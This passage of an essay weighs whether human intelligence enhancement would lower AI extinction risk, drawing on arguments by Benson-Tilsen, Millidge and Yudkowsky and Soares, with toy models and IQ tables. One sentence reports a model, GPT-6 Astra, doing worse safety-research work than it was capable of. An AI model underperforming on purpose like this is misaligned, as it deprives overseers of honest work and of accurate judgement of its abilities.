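The commenter then considered how enhancement might do better than this. There could be a range of intelligence in which people are smart enough to build a dangerous AI but not smart enough to realise they shouldn't, much like the dangerous range Wei Dai had described in 2011, and enhancement might lift people above it. The commenter didn't think this fitted the facts, because raw intelligence and good sense about AI seem more or less independent. That is a fair description of people alive today. The range might extend beyond the intelligence of anyone now living, but then nobody can check whether it has an upper end.

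Enhancement might instead improve the executives and politicians who make the decisions. The commenter replied that shifting the whole population would take tens of millions of geniuses, and nobody is going to produce that many before superintelligence. The commenter's other objection doesn't depend on timing. Millions of people are already smarter than the heads of the US government and OpenAI, the commenter argued, and the reasons they aren't in charge would still apply to a few thousand new geniuses.

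The commenter had more sympathy for selecting embryos for personality as well as intelligence, but said the science for this doesn't exist yet. An update in December 2025 added that even if it did, there was no reason to expect parents' choices to produce proportionally more truth-seeking people who would help with AI risk than people who would run AI companies.

A simple model shows when the objection holds. Suppose that the speed of capabilities research is proportional to *n*<sup>*α*</sup>, where *n* is the number of very able people doing it, and that the speed of alignment research is proportional to *m*<sup>*β*</sup> for its own *m* people. If enhancement multiplies both groups by *k*, the speed of alignment relative to capabilities changes by a factor of

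*k*<sup>*β* − *α*</sup>.

If *α* and *β* are equal, this is 1 and the commenter is right. If *k* is 2, *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.5, alignment gains 15 percent relative to capabilities. If the exponents are swapped, it loses 13 percent. So enhancement helps only if extra talent speeds up alignment more than capabilities research, or if enhanced people choose alignment more often than today's geniuses do.

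### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen set out his reasons for expecting enhancement to help in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, in November 2025. One is the reversal test that Roko's readers had argued about, which requires an explanation of why the present level of intelligence should happen to be the best one. Bostrom and Ord published the test in 2006 as a way to detect status quo bias, the habit of preferring the current state of things just because it is current.

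Bostrom and Ord also had a version of their argument for people who object to the change itself. They imagined that a chemical gets into the water supply and slightly lowers everybody's intelligence, and that doctors make up for the loss with a gene therapy. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, and unless somebody intervenes, people will become smarter than they ever were. Hardly anyone would want to damage people's brains to prevent this. But people who would let intelligence rise in this case can't believe that the higher level is bad in itself.

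Benson-Tilsen argues that making people smarter would probably lower existential risk, because making them less smart wouldn't lower it and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one. He acknowledges that this isn't really a proof.

The first line is the weak part because less able people would take longer to build an AGI. Unless the risk is at its lowest at the current average ability, a small change in ability in one direction must reduce it, but the test doesn't show which direction. It also doesn't rule out that average ability has little effect on the risk, which is effectively what the commenter predicted.

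### Why good outcomes might need more brainpower

Benson-Tilsen's more substantial argument is that doing good takes more understanding than doing harm. Anybody with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. A pile of nuclear material that melts down is much easier to make than one that produces usable power. A safe AGI may also have to work the first time. People would then have to design it mostly by thinking, and he expects extra brainpower to help most with such problems.

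This supports enhancement less directly than he suggests. Suppose AGI requires *N* more ideas, making it safe requires another *M*, and people come up with *r* ideas a year. AGI becomes possible after *N*/*r* years, and the safety ideas are complete *M*/*r* years later. If enhancement doubles *r*, both take half as long. AGI still comes first, but the gap between them halves. If the gap was 30 years for ordinary researchers, a 15-year halt would be much too short for them but just long enough for enhanced ones.

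The argument therefore supports combining enhancement with a halt, but gives little reason to expect much from enhancement alone. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to agree. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that even people much smarter than Einstein probably couldn't solve alignment during an arms race.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks enhancement would weaken the motive for building AGI. People want AGI because it might cure cancer, extend life and make everybody rich, and they would have less reason to gamble on it if millions of geniuses were already doing these things. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that companies are building AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper and easier to control than any human, not because they fear a shortage of clever people.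 Benson-Tilsen replied that a company can always say somebody else will build it anyway, but that this excuse wouldn't work against a global ban. Opponents of a ban would have to argue that the world needs AGI's benefits, and enhancement would offer another way to get them.

That seems right about the public argument. It is less convincing about motives, because much of the money for the AI race now comes from some of the richest companies in history. He also suggests, more speculatively, that unhappy childhoods drive some gifted people into AI research, and that they would have been happier growing up among more children like themselves. He doesn't know whether this applies to 4 percent of them or 40 percent.

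Finally, he expects smarter researchers to see the danger. Someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood is alarmed by the first thousand cases of an epidemic, when most people see only a small number. Similarly, a sufficiently able AI researcher might stop after understanding what a self-improving AI could do. He admits that very clever people can still fool themselves, but he thinks this gets harder as the danger becomes more concrete to them. And if many obviously smarter people said that AGI was too dangerous to build, the remaining builders would struggle to keep up their morale.

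Events in 2023 count against the last step. In May of that year, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, yet they all continued to build AI. They may not have understood the danger as vividly as Benson-Tilsen hopes smarter people would, but they clearly knew about it, and each could believe that a less careful rival would build it first.

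### Benson-Tilsen's case against himself

He then looked for every reason enhancement might do harm. He doesn't believe all of them, but writes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that some give him "some real pause". He assumes everyone has access to the technology, partly because restricting it would be unfair and probably impossible, and partly because the assumption makes enhancement harder to defend, since its supporters can't promise to give it only to good people.

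He divides capabilities research into "Red" work, which scales up proven methods with a lot of money and computers, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. His guesses about what enhancement would do to each part of the problem come out roughly like this:

| Activity | What mainly limits it | Effect of more very able people |
|---|---|---|
| Blue research | Difficult ideas | A large direct speed-up, and it is hard to regulate because it can run on ordinary computers |
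| Red research | Computers and money | A smaller direct speed-up, but high salaries attract many of the new people |
| Alignment research | Difficult ideas, patience and judgement | A speed-up mainly from extremely able people |
| Regulation | Explaining, persuading and negotiating | A small speed-up |

The race that matters most is between two of these rows, capabilities and alignment, and Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why alignment might lose. Capabilities researchers can see what current systems do badly and try to fix it, and they can combine one new training method with many existing designs. Alignment researchers often make progress by learning why an approach can't work. He compares this to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians proved that whole families of methods couldn't settle it, so a newcomer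 who doesn't know those results is likely to waste years, and so would most of a thousand newcomers working at the same time.

In the model above, this means *β* is smaller than *α*. This isn't true of all alignment research, since Anthropic's agents repaired measurable faults in small models by trying many things at once. Benson-Tilsen thinks most of the important problems will appear only in real AGIs, where nobody can work that way.

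The first parents to use a controversial enhancement technology may also be unusually willing to ignore warnings, and might raise their children to do the same. A gifted generation that formed its own close community could make the same mistakes and be too sure of itself to listen to anyone else. Enhancement might also raise ability without raising wisdom. He writes that a three-year-old who suddenly had an adult's strength and self-control wouldn't do much damage, but one who had only the strength would be a disaster.

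### Do smarter people have better judgement?

A reader of the second essay argued that strategic competence now seems to have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. The reader estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and that almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, weren't trying to do anything about AI risk. Ten years ago, one could say they hadn't thought about it, but the reader believed that explanation no longer held.

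The estimate of 11 million people with an IQ above 145 is shaky. It assumes an average IQ of 100 worldwide, and falls to about a million if the average is 90. A later estimate by country gave 7.5 million. The inference has a bigger problem, though, because hardly anybody of any ability works on AI risk. Suppose that only a tenth of the roughly 1,400 people at AI safety organisations have an IQ above 145 (a guess). That is one in 54,000 of the 7.5 million, compared with one in 6 million of everybody else, so very smart people would be about 120 times as likely to do this work. But AI companies also hire smart people, and the same calculation would make intelligence look like a cause of building AGI. Measuring whether the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers rises with ability would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have done it.

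Benson-Tilsen didn't change his mind much, partly because he doesn't know what to make of anecdotes about people's IQs. He still expected enhancement to be very valuable, but said the question also makes it important to influence other traits, for example through good parenting, and to raise enhanced children in a sensible culture.

Psychologists, including Stanovich and West in the work Roko cited, have studied easier versions of this question. Dan Kahan and his colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans a table of results to interpret. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers interpreted it better. When the same numbers were about gun control, they did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. They also disagreed with their political opponents more than people who were worse with numbers did. Replications have had mixed results.

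The evidence from forecasting is slightly more hopeful. The best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's tournaments scored higher on intelligence tests than about 80 percent of the population, while ordinary volunteers scored higher than about 70 percent. So intelligence helps, but people can forecast very well without being geniuses.

None of this is strong evidence about enhancement, because the studies cover ordinary people, the tasks take minutes or months, and everybody eventually learns the right answer. The evidence on experts who disagree about AI itself covers only a few people. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could destroy humanity, while LeCun has dismissed the idea. Their disagreement would be hard to explain by a difference in intelligence.

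### How much smarter?

Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment gains most from extremely able people, while capabilities research also benefits from having more fairly able ones. If so, a small enhancement and a large one could have opposite effects. Here is what happens if everybody gains 5 IQ points, assuming scores follow the normal curve.

| IQ above | Now | After a 5-point gain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
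| 130 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 21 | 2.1 times |
| 145 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 260 | 2.8 times |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 8,200 | 3.9 times |
| 180 | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 3.5 million | 5.9 times |

In a generation of 100 million people, the change adds about 2.5 million above 130 and only 24 above 180, although the group above 180 grows fastest in proportion to its size. AI companies could hire from the 2.5 million straight away. The 24 could help with alignment only if they found out about it, cared about it and turned out to be good at it. The commenter's objection is therefore most convincing for gains of this size, which are close to what embryo selection offers.

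Yudkowsky and Soares want a much larger increase in intelligence, for a different reason. *If Anyone Builds It* compares present researchers to alchemists, who felt sure they could turn lead into gold and were always wrong. In their view, people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't.

Suppose that 1 percent of proposed solutions to alignment are correct. A team accepts a correct one 90 percent of the time and a wrong one with probability *f*. The chance that a solution the team accepts really is correct is

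0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × *f*).

If *f* is 20 percent, this is only about 4 percent. With these invented numbers, raising it to 90 percent would require *f* to fall to 0.1 percent, so enhanced researchers would have to be fooled 200 times less often. Producing proposals faster doesn't help, so a team that was only more productive would reach a false solution sooner. No study suggests that a few more IQ points would make researchers that reliable, and in 2013 Muehlhauser doubted that even many more would. We can only guess whether people far beyond the present range of intelligence would be, because there aren't any to test.

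### Would enhanced people share our values?

Large gains in intelligence would also raise the problem of what the enhanced people value. Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, imagines enhancement on an industrial scale, with lab-grown eggs and sperm, artificial wombs, and selection among millions of embryos. He thinks this might produce people with IQs of 300 or more, though he warns that such extrapolations should be treated with caution. At a very rough cost of $100,000 each, $1 trillion a year would pay for ten million such people, about as many as are born in China annually. Society would soon depend on their decisions, so their values would matter as much as an AI's.

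Millidge argues that enhanced people's values would be harder to get right than an AI's. We know that people can be selfish, plot against each other and become worse when they gain power. Developers can read much of an AI's reasoning, go back to an earlier version, retrain it and run copies through thousands of tests, none of which is possible with a person. Parents might select for kindness, but geneticists have no data on how genes affect personality so far outside the normal range, and each experiment would take twenty years. Developers also have to align only one set of weights, which they can then copy, whereas every enhanced person is different. He asks whether we would execute people or lock them up forever if a tenth of a generation turned out to be sociopaths with an IQ of 300.

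He is right that people have far more control over an AI, but that control has not yet made AIs reliable. OpenAI could inspect and retrain GPT-6 Astra as much as it liked, and the model still did worse work on safety research than it was capable of.

The variety of people may also be an advantage. In the discussion of *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, one reader thought it would be fine if 1 percent of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the rest could deal with them. Suppose that any mind, human or artificial, has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If a company runs a thousand copies of one AI, there is a 10 percent chance that all of them are dangerous. Of a thousand people who vary independently, about a hundred are dangerous, and there is practically no chance that they are the majority. However, the chance that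 at least one is dangerous is

1 − 0.9<sup>1000</sup>,

which is practically certain. So variety protects us if it takes a majority to cause a catastrophe, and makes things worse if one brilliant person can do it alone. It also protects us less if parents all select for the same traits, since the children may then share the same faults.

The reply argues that a mind's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is built and brought up. A slightly altered human in a slightly altered society should therefore have values much like ours, while an AI is a new kind of mind made largely from scratch. Enhanced people would grow up in many different families, with no company controlling them, and would need the same air and food as everyone else. Change would also come slowly enough for governments to respond. The post even says that a future in which enhanced people killed all the others would be very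 bad but "still a human future".

Smoothness is a good argument for small changes but a weak one for an IQ of 300, because many small shifts can add up to a large one. Millidge points out that most past societies would consider our values a terrible decline, and he sees no reason why enhanced people's values wouldn't drift away from ours. He also thinks that people learn the moral values we care about most from culture and language, which AI can learn from too, so being human gives nobody special access to them. According to the reply to Millidge, some change is legitimate, because people who become wiser and think carefully may come to value what they should have valued all along. It is hard to tell from outside whether a change is legitimate or just drift.

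Drift could be faster in an adult who upgrades repeatedly. *Biological superintelligence the holy grail of AI safety* suggests that a radical upgrade might affect someone more than the strongest psychedelic drug, and that keeping one's values and character would then be as hard as keeping a self-improving AI safe. A child born after embryo selection never goes through such a change. To get some evidence, a reader of the reply to Millidge proposed checking whether the values of very intelligent children change more at puberty than those of other children. The study would be cheap, but puberty is a much milder change than the ones that worry Millidge.

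In another LessWrong discussion, a critic thought enhanced humans might eventually replace everyone else. Asked where the danger begins, the critic said people would have to be so much cleverer than the police that they could reliably get away with crimes, and suggested looking at IQs of 200 to 250. Both sides agreed that slow or limited enhancement was not much of a threat. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to stay below the dangerous level by enhancing people gradually, starting with visibly altruistic ones, and having them work in a carefully designed institution. They concede that worrying about a power grab would still be reasonable. Their plan requires a level of ability high enough to solve alignment but low enough for ordinary institutions to cope with, and nobody knows whether such a level exists.
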